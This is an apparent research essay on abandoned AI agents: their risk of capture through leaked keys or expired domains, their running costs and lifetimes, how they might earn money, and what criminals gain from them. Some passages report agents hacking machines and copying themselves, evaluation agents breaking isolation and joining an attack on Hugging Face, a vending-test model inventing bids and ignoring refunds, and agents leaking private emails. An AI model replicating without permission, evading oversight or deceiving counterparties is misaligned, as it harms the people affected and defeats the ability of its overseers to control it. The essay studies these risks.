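An abandoned agent's risk of capture through a leak depends mainly on how likely a leak is, which the planted-key tests don't measure. Suppose a leak has an independent chance $h$ of happening each month. The chance of at least one leak within $m$ months is then $1-(1-h)^m$, as with repeated attempts at steering. The hobbyist's $50 might last seven to seventeen months without a long conversation history. If $h$ is 1%, a number chosen only for illustration, the chance of a leak is about 7% over seven months and 16% over seventeen. Halving $h$ would roughly halve the risk of capture by this route, but it makes almost no difference whether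 thieves need ten seconds or a whole day to act on a leak.

$h$ may be lower for abandoned agents than for agents in general, because many leaks come from things people do, such as uploading a folder to GitHub without checking what is in it, and an operator who has gone no longer does them. If the hobbyist made that mistake on the first day, a thief probably used the key within the hour, and the hobbyist then had a chance to notice the bill and replace the key. Keys that still work when an operator disappears have mostly survived the period when the operator could leak them by mistake.

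But an agent can leak its own key. The OpenClaw agents that Shapira and colleagues tested gave private emails to strangers who asked for them, and an agent with access to its credentials might hand those over too, or publish them along with its code. Somebody may also find a flaw in the agent's software, exposing every machine that nobody updates. In that case $h$ jumps for all of them on the same day, and the formula's assumption that months are independent fails.

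An agent whose control page is left open to the internet, like the hundreds that Krebs on Security reported, has usually been exposed since the operator set it up. The first interval has therefore already passed when the operator leaves. Strangers may arrive quickly. The security firm Pillar puts the delay at two to eight hours for model servers left open in this way. An agent whose page has been open for months may well have been captured before it was abandoned. If it wasn't, strangers must have missed it or found nothing they wanted, and the operator's departure doesn't make it easier to find or more attractive to them.

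The wallet's key has no set date of exposure either. (A stranger might also talk the agent into sending the money, as happened with Grok's wallet, and for that the clock starts when strangers can write to it.)

### The PlugX worm

PlugX is a program for controlling other people's computers remotely, popular with hackers linked to the Chinese state. One variant is a worm that copies itself to USB drives and from there to new computers. The Chinese government paid a group known as Mustang Panda to develop it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. An infected computer contacts a control server and waits for commands. In *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road*, an analysis for the security company Sophos, Szappanos traced outbreaks in Papua New Guinea, Ghana and elsewhere to a version with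 a single control address in its settings. This was the numerical internet address of a rented server rather than a domain name.

In September 2023 two researchers at the French security company Sekoia found that nothing was answering at that address, and they obtained it for $7. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that their server was soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second from infected computers. Between 90,000 and 100,000 different internet addresses contacted it each day, and more than 2.5 million, from over 170 countries, did so over six months. This isn't a count of infected computers, because a home connection's address can change many times in six months.

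The worm could not reliably distinguish its makers from anyone else. Its messages were encrypted, but half of the key was in the program and the control server supplied the other half. Aimé and Meslay point out that whoever owned the server could send the infected machines any command. A single response was enough to make the worm delete itself from a computer. Anyone could have taken over the abandoned program for a few dollars, but apparently nobody did until Sekoia's researchers bought the address.

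It is unclear how long the address had been available. Aimé and Meslay date one of the worm's files to July 2020 but mark as uncertain how long the original control server stayed up after that. The address may have been free for about three years, or for only a short time before they checked. Security Affairs quotes Sekoia as saying that machines were still calling in "almost four years after its initial launch", but that is the age of the worm. A computer that called in 2023 may have been infected from a USB drive just a week earlier.

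The later clean-up gives a firmer minimum, since some machines were still infected at least eleven months after Sekoia bought the address. The purchase stopped the worm's makers from commanding these machines through that address. Sekoia left the worm in place at first and offered national authorities the means to delete it. The U.S. Department of Justice obtained its first warrant in August 2024 and had removed the worm from about 4,258 American computers and networks by January 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that ten countries took part in a clean-up that sent removal commands to 5,539 internet addresses. That is far fewer than the daily count from the first six months.

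PlugX shows that strangers don't always take available resources quickly. Sophos had published the PlugX server address in March 2023, so attackers did not need to discover it. The address probably went unclaimed because rented server addresses have no equivalent of Verisign's deletion list. Somebody has to know that a particular address matters, notice that it has gone quiet and then obtain it. Aimé and Meslay say their $7 method has worked in other cases too, so this was probably not an isolated oversight.

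An abandoned agent could be in a similar position if it takes instructions from an address that only its operator knew about. But the PlugX worm doesn't use a language model, and the owners of infected computers unknowingly pay for everything it needs. The hobbyist's agent has its own bills, so it may stop running before a stranger finds it.

### The two intervals compared

The table gives both intervals for each kind of resource. The times in the third column apply only to resources that somebody does take.

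| Resource | Abandonment to exposure | Exposure to takeover | Share ever taken | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .com domain | Rest of the paid term, then usually 43 to 80 days; longer with automatic renewal | Zero seconds for 9.5% of deleted names; within a day for 13% | About 20% within 300 days of expiry, not counting auctions | Good: millions of names, but from 2015 to 2018 |
| Amazon cloud key | No set time; may never happen | 17 minutes on average after public posting, then perhaps longer before any model use | Unknown | Fair for speed: planted keys, with few details on numbers. None for how often keys leak |
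| Key from a model company | No set time; may never happen | Not measured in these tests | Unknown | Indirect: thieves look for these keys |
| Open control page or model server | Often none, because it was open before abandonment | Two to eight hours for model servers, by Pillar's figure | Unknown | Weak for agents: hundreds of open pages, with no record of who took them |
| Wallet key | No set time; may never happen | Not measured in these tests | Unknown | None on timing |
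| Control address of the PlugX worm | Unknown | Unknown; at most about three years | Taken, but only one case | Good on the cost and the takeover date, poor on when the address came free |

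## How long unattended agents last and whether they can support themselves

The agent may stop running before a stranger can capture it. The stranger may have to wait seven to nine months for the newsletter's domain, and the agent's keys may never leak. How long the agent lasts depends on what it costs to run, on accidents such as a crash or a closed account, and on whether it can earn money or move to another server when something fails.

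### Why agents stop

An agent on a rented server can lapse for at least six reasons.

| Cause | What stops | Could the agent recover without an operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Spent model balance | Model calls, though the host and plain shell jobs carry on | Yes, if its settings already name a free fallback model |
| Expired or refused card | The server, and everything on it | Only if a copy already runs elsewhere, or a wallet can pay |
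| Ended free tier | Whatever was free, such as the server or the model | Yes, if it moves to another free service in time |
| Retired model | Calls to that model | Yes, if its settings name another one |
| Crash | The program or the whole machine | Usually, if the machine restarts the program automatically and the fault doesn't recur |
| Ban | One account, with a model company, a host or a website | Only by opening another account, which may require proof of identity |

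An agent that can't recover from any of these stops at whichever comes first. Counted in days from the operator's departure, its lifetime is

$$L=\min\left(\frac{B}{c},\;T_{card},\;T_{tier},\;T_{model},\;T_{crash},\;T_{ban}\right),$$

where $B$ is the prepaid model balance, $c$ is the daily cost of model calls, and each $T$ is the time until the event in its subscript. Extra money helps only while $B/c$ is the smallest term. If the card that pays for the hobbyist's server expires in four months, leaving $500 in the model account instead of $50 may add nothing.

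The daily cost depends heavily on the model's price, so the table below shows how long the hobbyist's $50 would last at three illustrative prices. The middle column assumes that the newsletter itself uses a million tokens a week. (Model companies charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, so a single price is a simplification.)

| Price per million tokens | Heartbeats only, starting afresh each time | Heartbeats and newsletter | Heartbeats carrying the full history |
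|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 6 to 14 years | 4 to 6 years | 15 weeks |
| $1 | 7 to 17 months | 4 to 7 months | 10 days |
| $5 | 6 to 15 weeks | 4 to 6 weeks | 2 days |

An agent on a cheap model will run until the card stops working or the model is retired, rather than until the balance runs out. If the model is expensive, the agent will probably run out of money before the domain expires. Harder work costs far more than heartbeats, and one ambitious job could use up the hobbyist's whole balance. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a spending limit of $50 per project for tests on freelance work, or $150 with the more expensive Fable 5 model.

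An agent can sometimes keep working when an account it tries to use has no credit. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), which summarises work by the AI testing organisation METR, describes how Claude Opus 4.6 had a password for using the older GPT-3.5 model. The account had no credit, so Opus searched the web for a free model and used that. But Opus itself was still running on somebody's paid account. An agent whose own model calls fail can't search for a replacement, because searching requires a model, so the agent or somebody else has to set up a fallback beforehand.

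Unlike the other causes, retiring a model can stop every agent that depends on it on the same day, whatever their balances. *Persona self-replication experiment*, a post from April 2026, describes a related case in which OpenAI switched off GPT-4o in its chat interface despite protests from users who had become attached to characters running on it.

### Agents on a company's account

Suppose an employee sets up the same newsletter agent on an employer's accounts and then changes jobs. The model company bills monthly, so there is no prepaid balance to run out, and the finance department replaces the card before it expires. At $1 per million tokens, the heartbeats cost between $35 and $88 a year, which is probably too little for anyone to question. The agent could run for years, until the company retires the model or something breaks. It is less completely abandoned than the hobbyist's agent,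 since an administrator who found it could switch it off.

Many companies have no routine for finding such agents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026, and only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents. In the previous year, 82% had discovered agents they hadn't known about. The association's headline is that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents, but the survey result is about agents that respondents had already discovered. Agents can also lapse because they need a person's approval and nobody answers. At 24% of the organisations, people take part in most of the agents' tasks.

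Most forgotten company agents may not be running. The security company Arrakis examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over twelve weeks. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reported in October 2026 that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180. Some agents run monthly or quarterly, so a 60-day gap doesn't prove that anybody forgot them, though a 180-day gap is harder to explain that way.

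Outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents through an unsigned webhook, a web address that starts an agent without checking who sent the request. If Arrakis counts an agent as dormant after 60 days, these make up about 19% of all the agents it examined. Across all agents, 22.9% had at least one unsecured trigger, a slightly broader category that includes triggers that accept the same request twice. The two shares are close, so dormant agents look about as open to outsiders as the rest. Forgetting an agent doesn't seem to cause unsecured triggers, but it makes people less likely to fix them.

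A dormant agent spends nothing on model calls, so a prepaid balance doesn't run down. Its credentials may last too, since Arrakis found that 19% of agents had non-expiring keys or tokens in their settings. A stranger could therefore still find something to capture years later. But the agent makes no progress towards independence while it is dormant, because it doesn't earn money or copy itself.

Arrakis reported on its own customers, and Token Security, which sells protection for AI agents, commissioned the survey and helped write its questions. Both vendors benefit if forgotten agents look common and dangerous. More importantly, neither study measured how long an agent keeps running with nobody in charge. The date of an agent's last run shows how long it has been idle, but not how long it ran unattended before that. An estimate like the one for expired domains would need the dates when each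 agent's operator stopped paying attention and when the agent stopped running.

### An agent built to pay its own way

Conway Research's *Automaton*, which eggsyntax mentions, is a free program for running agents that must pay for their own computing. When an automaton first starts, it creates an Ethereum wallet, uses it to obtain an API key and begins work on a prompt from its creator. It uses a leading model while it has plenty of money. When its balance gets low, it switches to a cheaper model, slows its heartbeat and drops inessential tasks. When the balance is close to zero, it makes as few model calls as it can and looks for any source of income, and it stops if the balance reaches zero.

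Cutting costs like this can make a balance last much longer. Suppose an automaton has $10 and spends $1 a day, then drops to $0.10 a day when half the money is gone. It lasts 55 days, 5 at the higher rate and 50 at the lower one, instead of 10.

An automaton can also rent a new virtual machine, put money in a new wallet and start a copy there with a prompt it has written. It can edit most of its own code. In principle, these abilities cover nearly everything in Qu and colleagues' four levels. But automatons run on Conway Cloud, and the project's creator buys the servers. If Conway Cloud closed, parents and copies would stop together unless some of them had found another host, so the standard arrangement is still at Level 2. The creator can also use a command to top up an automaton's account, so one that survives for a long time hasn't necessarily earned anything.

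*Surviving as an AI Agent* (Tiphis) is a post that an agent called Fortune Cat supposedly wrote about itself. It had been running on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours, had taken over 160 turns and had about $7.61 left. The post lists ways of making money that it presents as working, such as writing technical articles for tips and selling access to software tools, but it gives no income from any of them and ends by asking for tips. It doesn't give the starting balance either, so Fortune Cat may have earned nothing and only spent what its creator put in. At $1 per million tokens, the hobbyist's agent would last 230 hours, or just under ten days, on $50 with no income, even with the most wasteful heartbeat setting.

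Fortune Cat had also started 371 worker agents, all of which had stopped. They were meant to be short-lived, so this doesn't show how often copies survive, but according to the post, some failed because of network faults, timeouts or too little money. Dev.to, the website where the post appeared, reportedly bans accounts that publish more than two articles a day, so an agent that publishes more to earn faster there risks losing its account.

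### Earning money

An agent like the hobbyist's wouldn't need to earn much. If a small server costs $5 a month and tokens cost $1 per million, the server, heartbeats and newsletter would cost about $12 to $17 a month in total. One $200 job would cover these costs for about a year.

The Remote Labor Index measures how well agents do jobs of this sort. It consists of 240 real projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, including floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with what a professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety reported 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* has 16.1%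 for Fable 5, from a point when evaluators had scored only 218 of the projects.)

Whether a 15.8% success rate could support an agent depends on what it spends on failures. If clients pay only for work they accept, the agent breaks even when

$$qV \ge C,$$

where $q$ is the share of jobs that clients accept, $V$ is the price of a job and $C$ is the cost of attempting one. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* puts the average value of a project at $632.60. Fable 5 would then earn about $100 per attempt, against a cost of up to $150. Opus 4.8 would earn $53 against up to $50, and GPT-5.5 would earn $40 against up to $50.

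These results are surprisingly close to breaking even. They may understate the agents' prospects, because the costs are spending limits that the Center for AI Safety set high enough for most projects to finish below them. But half of the projects were worth $200 or less, and at $200 a job, Fable 5 would earn only about $32 per attempt. The average price is appropriate if agents do as well on expensive projects as on cheap ones. This is plausible, since the Center for AI Safety found that success rates didn't fall as projects took professionals longer.

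The calculation also assumes that the agent has a client, a complete brief, a professional's rate of pay, up to 24 hours on a full desktop computer and, where necessary, a powerful graphics processor. An abandoned agent would have to find all of these for itself. The index leaves out work that requires direct contact with clients. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, warn that its tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that agents could do a whole profession's work.

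An agent might do better by accepting only the jobs it is good at, but it would have to identify them. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge from a leading agent and adjusted its pass mark until its verdicts agreed with those of human evaluators on earlier models. On newer models, the judge passed far too much work. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while humans passed 6.3%. An unattended agent that overrated its own work to the same degree would send clients a lot of bad work, and Upwork or its clients might shut it out before it had earned much.

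AI agents may find it harder to get work than to do it. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 was given $5,000 and four days of internet access and told to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in four runs. Four days is a short time to build a business, but $5,000 is a hundred times what the hobbyist left behind. In another experiment, Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days.

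Other shops have done better. Anthropic had Claude run a real shop, which started to make money in its second phase, after Claude stopped giving away so many products and discounts. In a simulated year of running vending machines, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The model invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored customers who should have received refunds. An agent that traded this way with real people might earn well for a time and then lose its payment account. In both cases, the testers gave the agent a business to manage, so it didn't have to start one.

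Some ways of getting money need less skill than freelance work. *Personality self-replicators* lists donations, entertainment and scams, and says that some experiments in self-funding agents have succeeded while many have failed. eggsyntax adds that hype is hard to separate from fact, since people sell guides to making money with OpenClaw. An agent that needs $15 a month could conceivably cover that with tips, and its score on the Remote Labor Index has little bearing on whether it would get them.

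### Copying and moving

An agent that can pay its bills still needs to replace any server it loses. *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025) breaks replication down into 86 tasks. The models tested could rent cloud machines and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled with the identity checks that companies require of new customers and with setting up agents that keep running reliably for long periods. Black and colleagues concluded that these models posed no credible threat of replicating on their own.

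Models have improved since. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks performance on simplified replication tasks, and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes the increase as fast. But completing the tasks separately is easier than completing them in a row, and the institute doesn't claim that a model that passes every part of RepliBench could replicate from start to finish.

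Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, instructing agents to break into another machine and set up a working copy of a language model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, which is nine months older. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, but it refused more than half the time, so it succeeded in about 15% of all runs. The Claude and GPT models' weights aren't public, so these models installed copies of Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. Qwen models could copy themselves, and the best of them succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse.

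In one run, a Qwen model in Canada copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first prompt. Such chains often broke in laboratory tests. With a larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% for the original to 9% for its copy and 6% for the copy's copy.

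Air and colleagues supplied the target machines. Each had the necessary graphics processors, one easy security flaw and no defences, so the results don't show how many real machines an agent could take over. They do suggest that an agent could last without income, because the owner of a hijacked machine pays for the electricity and hardware. The agent would then depend on the owner not noticing, and a model running on an expensive processor is easier to notice than a newsletter.

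The hobbyist's agent wouldn't have to break into anything. Its text files take about a second to upload, and eggsyntax considers the rest of the setup well within the abilities of current models. The hard parts would be opening a new account and paying for it. Conway Cloud makes opening an account easier, because it sells virtual machines and model access for cryptocurrency and doesn't require a person to sign up. An agent with money could rent a second server there, though it would then depend on Conway.

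The agent might also need to switch models, for example because its old one has been retired. *Persona self-replication experiment* tested how much of a character survives the switch. The researchers took an "awakened" persona from Reddit, a prompt that tells the model it is a being in search of meaning, and trained a version of GPT-4o that readily adopted it. With help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the persona then specified what its successor should be like. The researchers trained an ordinary GPT-4o on 50 conversations written to that specification.

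Before and after training, the models rated seven descriptions of their own identity from −2 to +2, with no persona prompt. The ordinary GPT-4o rated the awakened identity 1.08 points below the average of the others before training and 1.38 points above it afterwards. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from a different company, rated it 0.25 points above the average before the same training and only 0.42 points above afterwards.

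In another test, the original persona had to tell its own answers from a copy's in 50 pairs. When the copy had the persona's prompt, the original was right 58% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Without the prompt, it was right 98% of the time. When GPT-4o was given the prompt but no extra training, the original mistook GPT-4o's answers for its own in 78% of pairs. Most of what made the persona recognisable seems to have been in the prompt. This is slightly at odds with the post's claim that moving a prompt to another model generally doesn't preserve a persona well, but it is encouraging for an agent that consists of text files. The test covered only how the persona talks, not whether it could still run a server or write a newsletter after the move.

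### Lasting when somebody wants to stop it

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 judged that long autonomous operation was not yet feasible. The replication results came out three months later, as did METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which examined the most capable agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

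80,000 Hours explains that it is much easier for an agent to start operating than to keep operating, because an agent that has to evade investigators must get many steps right in a row, and a single bad mistake can expose it. If it handled each step correctly 98% of the time, it would get through 100 steps without a mistake only about 13% of the time.

An abandoned agent may never face this problem, because nobody is looking for it. The hobbyist's agent can make mistakes for months with no worse result than a dull newsletter. METR's finding therefore applies more to agents that have attracted attention, for instance by running scams, than to unnoticed ones. The agents METR studied also had the advantage of using their company's computers and having no bills to pay.

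The same is true of a larger incident in July 2026. Help Net Security, drawing on a later METR investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation, which were supposed to work in isolation, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. They coordinated far more than a minimal rogue deployment needs to, but OpenAI was running the evaluation and could end it.

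The February judgement therefore no longer holds up well for copying or for starting an unauthorised deployment, but it holds up much better for the sustained operation an abandoned agent would need. In each success, people supplied something that an independent agent would have to find for itself, such as a paying client, a machine to move to or a company's computing budget. None of the tests required an agent to earn its costs, rent a new server with the money after losing the old one, and carry on for months. A small agent's files are easy to move and its bills are low, so the hardest part is probably finding somebody to pay it, especially if, like the hobbyist's agent, it has only been asked to write about synthesisers.

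## What an abandoned agent is worth to a captor

An agent that earns almost nothing may not be worth stealing. The capture argument holds only if somebody would bother to take an abandoned agent, which depends on what they could sell or use. Criminals already trade in most of an agent's parts, though usually in larger amounts than a synthesiser newsletter could supply.

### Model access

Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, traced a business that resells access to language models without permission. The two researchers work for the security company Pillar. They ran honeypots that looked like unprotected AI servers, and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days between December 2025 and January 2026. The business had three parts:

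1. A scanner, made up of many automated programs, searched the internet for AI servers that anyone could use without a password.
2. A validator tested the servers, on average two to eight hours after the scan. It tried placeholder API keys, listed the available models and checked how good their answers were.
3. A marketplace called silver.inc sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency.

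Cohen and Fogel couldn't tell whether silver.inc ran its own scanner or watched public scan results. Search engines such as Shodan already list machines that are open to the internet, so finding a target may take almost no effort.

The 35,000 sessions are a poor measure of the size of this business. SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in ‘Operation Bizarre Bazaar’* associates all of them with the operation, but Cohen and Fogel attribute them to several groups in their full report. The sessions were also attacks on decoys, so they are weak evidence of how many real servers the thieves took or how much they earned.

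The hobbyist's agent has a model key but no model server for this scanner to find. Thieves can also get keys with an infostealer, which is malware that copies passwords, keys and login tokens from an infected computer. Criminals sell the results in bundles and give some away as advertising. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined a free bundle from August 2026 that covered 5,871 infected machines, and found 24 API keys for AI services that still worked. If thieves give working keys away, a typical key probably isn't worth much, though they may not have checked whether the keys worked. Okta, which sells login security, adds that some newer infostealers look specifically for the settings files of AI tools.

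Current resale prices are low. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, reports discounts that sometimes reach 70% to 90% off standard subscription prices. Prices are low partly because resellers don't have to steal anything. A service called Poison Claude collects the $100 bonus credits that Amazon's cloud offers, each worth twice what the hobbyist left behind. It had nearly 900 active users when a configuration error exposed the number.

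Small balances can still be useful to a reseller. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, describes free software that pools many API keys and spreads customers' requests across them. A reseller using it could add a key with $50 on it and give it no further attention. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* also mentions resellers who deal in unused quotas, and the hobbyist's credit is more or less an unused quota.

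Victims can lose far more than $50. Okta describes recent cases in which a software architect was billed $25,000, an AI testing organisation lost $600,000 in credits, and another organisation lost nearly $1 million. In 2024, the security company Sysdig calculated that a customer using Anthropic's Claude 2 models could lose $46,000 a day, a figure it has since described as a modelled worst case. MSSP Alert relays an early case in which the victim's bill reached $30,000 after three hours.

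Thieves earn much less than their victims lose. At discounts of 40% to 90%, usage that costs a victim $25,000 would sell for $2,500 to $15,000, and the person who stole the key may get only part of that. The hobbyist's prepaid account limits the loss to $50 unless automatic top-ups are on. The forgotten company agent is a better target, because its key may have no spending limit and the company pays every month. But a sudden large bill is more likely than a small one to make somebody look for the agent.

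Some attackers don't need to make a profit. Business Standard (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike has seen "cost harvesting", in which an attacker runs up a victim's AI bill to do financial damage. Such an attacker would have little reason to target a hobbyist who has already abandoned their agent.

### What the agent can reach

By late January 2026, 60% of the traffic to Pillar's honeypots came from a separate campaign looking for servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to tools. These servers can give access to files, databases, Slack or GitHub. Cohen and Fogel think the attackers were preparing to move further into the networks behind the servers. Morin (2026) similarly warns in *LLMjacking* that people who buy stolen model access may have other plans for the victim's systems.

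A captor of this kind cares about what the agent is connected to, and may not care about its model credit. The newsletter agent gives access to a mailbox, a few chat accounts and some listings for used synthesisers. An agent that an employee set up to answer customers' questions might give access to the customer database. Two agents with the same software, the same model and the same $50 of credit could therefore be worth very different amounts to the captor.

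### Money

A thief with the key to a wallet can take its balance at face value without finding a buyer. On a public blockchain such as Ethereum, they can also look up the balance before deciding whether to try. But they can't learn anything about the model account until they have a key to test.

The best evidence that strangers choose targets by income comes from the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which lets people send cryptocurrency to a readable name such as alice.eth instead of a long wallet address. An owner who doesn't renew a name has 90 days after it expires to recover it. After that, anyone can buy it for the normal price plus a premium that starts at $100 million and falls to zero over 21 days.

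Whoever buys an expired name can redirect future payments to their own wallet, but doesn't get the old owner's balance. Muzammil, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Panning for gold.eth* that expired names usually keep pointing to the old wallet until a new owner changes them. Payments may therefore arrive normally for months and then go to a stranger. The researchers also found that none of the wallet programs they checked warned people about to send money.

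Muzammil and colleagues collected records for 3.1 million ENS names. Of these, 241,283 had gone to a new owner after expiring, and another 1.17 million had expired without a new owner taking them. Strangers therefore took about 17% of expired names, which is close to the share for .com domains.

The previous owners of the re-registered names had received $69,980 on average, compared with $21,400 for a random sample of expired names that nobody re-registered. The number of payments was almost the same in the two groups (25 and 24), as was the number of people paying (8 and 7). Buyers seem to have looked for large payments more than for many payments or payers. But the names they took were also shorter and eight times as likely to be a dictionary word, so some buyers may have wanted the name itself, regardless of what its previous owner had received.

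According to the study, 91% of the addresses that re-registered a name made a profit, averaging $4,700. A typical buyer can't expect that much, because the calculation appears to cover only buyers who received money from someone who had previously paid the old owner, which the researchers found for just 940 names. If those names averaged $4,700, the profit comes to about $18 for each of the 241,283 re-registered names. The true figure may be higher, since the method misses payments from people who had never paid the old owner.

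If the hobbyist had used an ENS name for tips and let it expire, a new owner could have collected later tips, but the agent would have kept its existing balance. A buyer choosing names by past income would probably have ignored the name.

### Reputation and traffic

People buy domain names for their history too. The security company Infoblox reported in August 2026 that people re-register about 65,000 expired domains a day, which make up about 20% of all new registrations. Because the 20% is a share of new registrations rather than of expired names, it is consistent with the earlier finding that four in five expired .com names stayed free. Infoblox's count also leaves out names that change hands before deletion.

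An old domain may have visitors, links from other websites and a good reputation with security software that treats new names as suspicious. Buyers include investors and security researchers as well as criminals. Infoblox could not work out how many of the names went into active use.

Infoblox's *$7 Million in Expired Domains Fuel a Streaming Empire* (2026) describes one criminal buyer, a group Infoblox calls Sable Squirrel. The group controls more than 10,000 domains and uses them for pirated football streams, gambling and malware. Infoblox found prices for about 160 of the group's expired domains, which cost more than $430,000 in total, or roughly $2,700 each. The $7 million in the title is an extrapolation to the rest of the collection, and it will be too high if prices were easier to find for expensive domains.

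Sable Squirrel's purchases included a former General Electric health site and a failed advertising company's domain, which thousands of websites still contact every day. The median time from purchase to use was about five days. The newsletter's domain has a year or two of history and perhaps a few links from synthesiser forums, so a buyer like this would have little use for it.

Someone who acquires an expired domain can also make money by selling it back. Infoblox once let one of its domains lapse, and the new owner asked for $40,000 to return it. Infoblox declined, and the asking price has since risen to more than $52,000. A captor can't sell an abandoned agent's domain back to an operator who no longer wants it.

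Even a useful domain can go unnoticed. Infoblox describes a marketing service's domain that was built into the pages of major media websites. After it expired, requests to it went unanswered for years, until a criminal group took it over in February 2026 and began sending the websites' visitors to malware.

An agent's accounts may have a reputation. Infoblox's *Sable Squirrel* (2026) reports that the group advertises its streams through hijacked developer accounts, which suggests that established accounts are useful to criminals. The report gives no price for such an account. If clients hired agents through a registry that attached customer ratings to a cryptographic key, a thief with the key would also get the ratings and could take jobs under the agent's name until bad reviews drove clients away.

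### The agent itself

The text files that make the agent distinctive are worth almost nothing to most captors, because anyone who wants an agent that writes about synthesisers can set one up in an afternoon and have it follow their instructions from the start. The memory files are a partial exception. They may record which readers are looking for which instruments and how the hobbyist writes to them, which would help a scammer.

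A captor can't easily create an audience that opens the agent's emails. That audience comes from the combination of the files, the mailbox and months of ordinary newsletters, and it lasts only while readers believe nothing has changed.

### The captor's sum

Suppose a captor gets into the hobbyist's server soon after the hobbyist leaves. The full $50 is still in the model account, the wallet holds $20, and the card charged $5 a month for the server expires in four months. The table gives estimates of what the captor could get by selling everything. The wallet balance and the value of the accounts are assumptions, and the server is priced at the same discounts as model access.

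| Part | Value to the hobbyist | What the captor might get |
|---|---|---|
| Model credit | $50 | $5 to $30 |
| Four months of server time | $20 | $2 to $12 |
| Wallet | $20 | $20 |
| Mailbox and chat accounts | Free to open | $0 to $5 |
| Domain | About $10 a year | Usually nothing |
| Text files | Hard to replace | Nothing |
| Total | | $27 to $67 |

The captor's costs come mostly from machines that turn out to have nothing worth taking. If examining one machine costs $c$ and a share $f$ of machines have something usable, the cost of each success is $c/f$. In Okta's bundle there was one working key for every 245 machines. At one cent per machine, a key costs about $2.45 to find, which leaves a profit on one that sells for $5 to $30. At ten cents per machine it costs about $24.50, and most of the profit is gone. (Okta's machines were infected computers, whose contents may differ from those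 of rented servers, and paying customers may get better bundles.)

Thieves can therefore make money from very low-value targets only if they automate the theft, so that no person has to look at each one. To take over the newsletter agent and give it a new job, someone would have to read its files and work out what it does. An hour of this work at $20 would cost between a third and three quarters of what the agent is worth.

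The captor could instead leave the agent running and collect the tips. They would take the wallet's $20 in either case, so keeping the agent is better only if

$$T(m-a) > V,$$

where $T$ is the number of months before something lapses, $m$ is what the agent brings in each month, $a$ is the monthly cost of the captor's attention, and $V$ is what the credit, server time and accounts would sell for. With $3 a month in tips, $1 for attention and four months to run, the left side is $8. $V$ is between $7 and $47, so selling is usually better.

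This inequality omits operating costs because the hobbyist is still paying them. An agent that loses money overall, and so could never become independent, can still be profitable for a captor. If the tips were $15 a month, the captor would make $56 by keeping the agent, which is more than its parts would sell for.

A dishonest captor could also use the newsletter to advertise a synthesiser that doesn't exist. One reader who paid $300 for it would bring in more than all the parts together. But the captor would need only the mailbox and the list of readers for this, and could write the email without the agent.

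### Selling the parts or keeping the agent

These numbers support the claim that captors want the parts more than the agent, at least for an agent as poor as this one. The criminal markets also fit the claim. A customer of silver.inc pays for a model's answers and has no use for somebody else's newsletter. Okta found software that picks AI logins out of stolen bundles. Sable Squirrel bought domains that had belonged to charities and news sites and used them for football streams.

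However, a captor can take an agent's parts without dismantling it. A reseller who copies the model key only spends the agent's credit, and the newsletter continues at least until that credit runs out.

Infoblox's *Dropcatch Scavengers* (2026) describes captors who keep abandoned malicious code running. Hackers often plant code in other people's websites that contacts a domain to find out where to send each visitor. When the hackers let the domain expire, the code keeps contacting it. The captors appear to watch for this, then buy the domain and send the visitors to their own scams or advertisements. One group has acquired more than 700 domains since 2023, though some were newly registered rather than expired, and another has more than 500.

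The second group delivers its advertising code only when a request matches the exact address that the original hackers planted. Its income depends on the old infection remaining, so it has a strong incentive not to clean up the websites. The same domain can pass through several groups this way.

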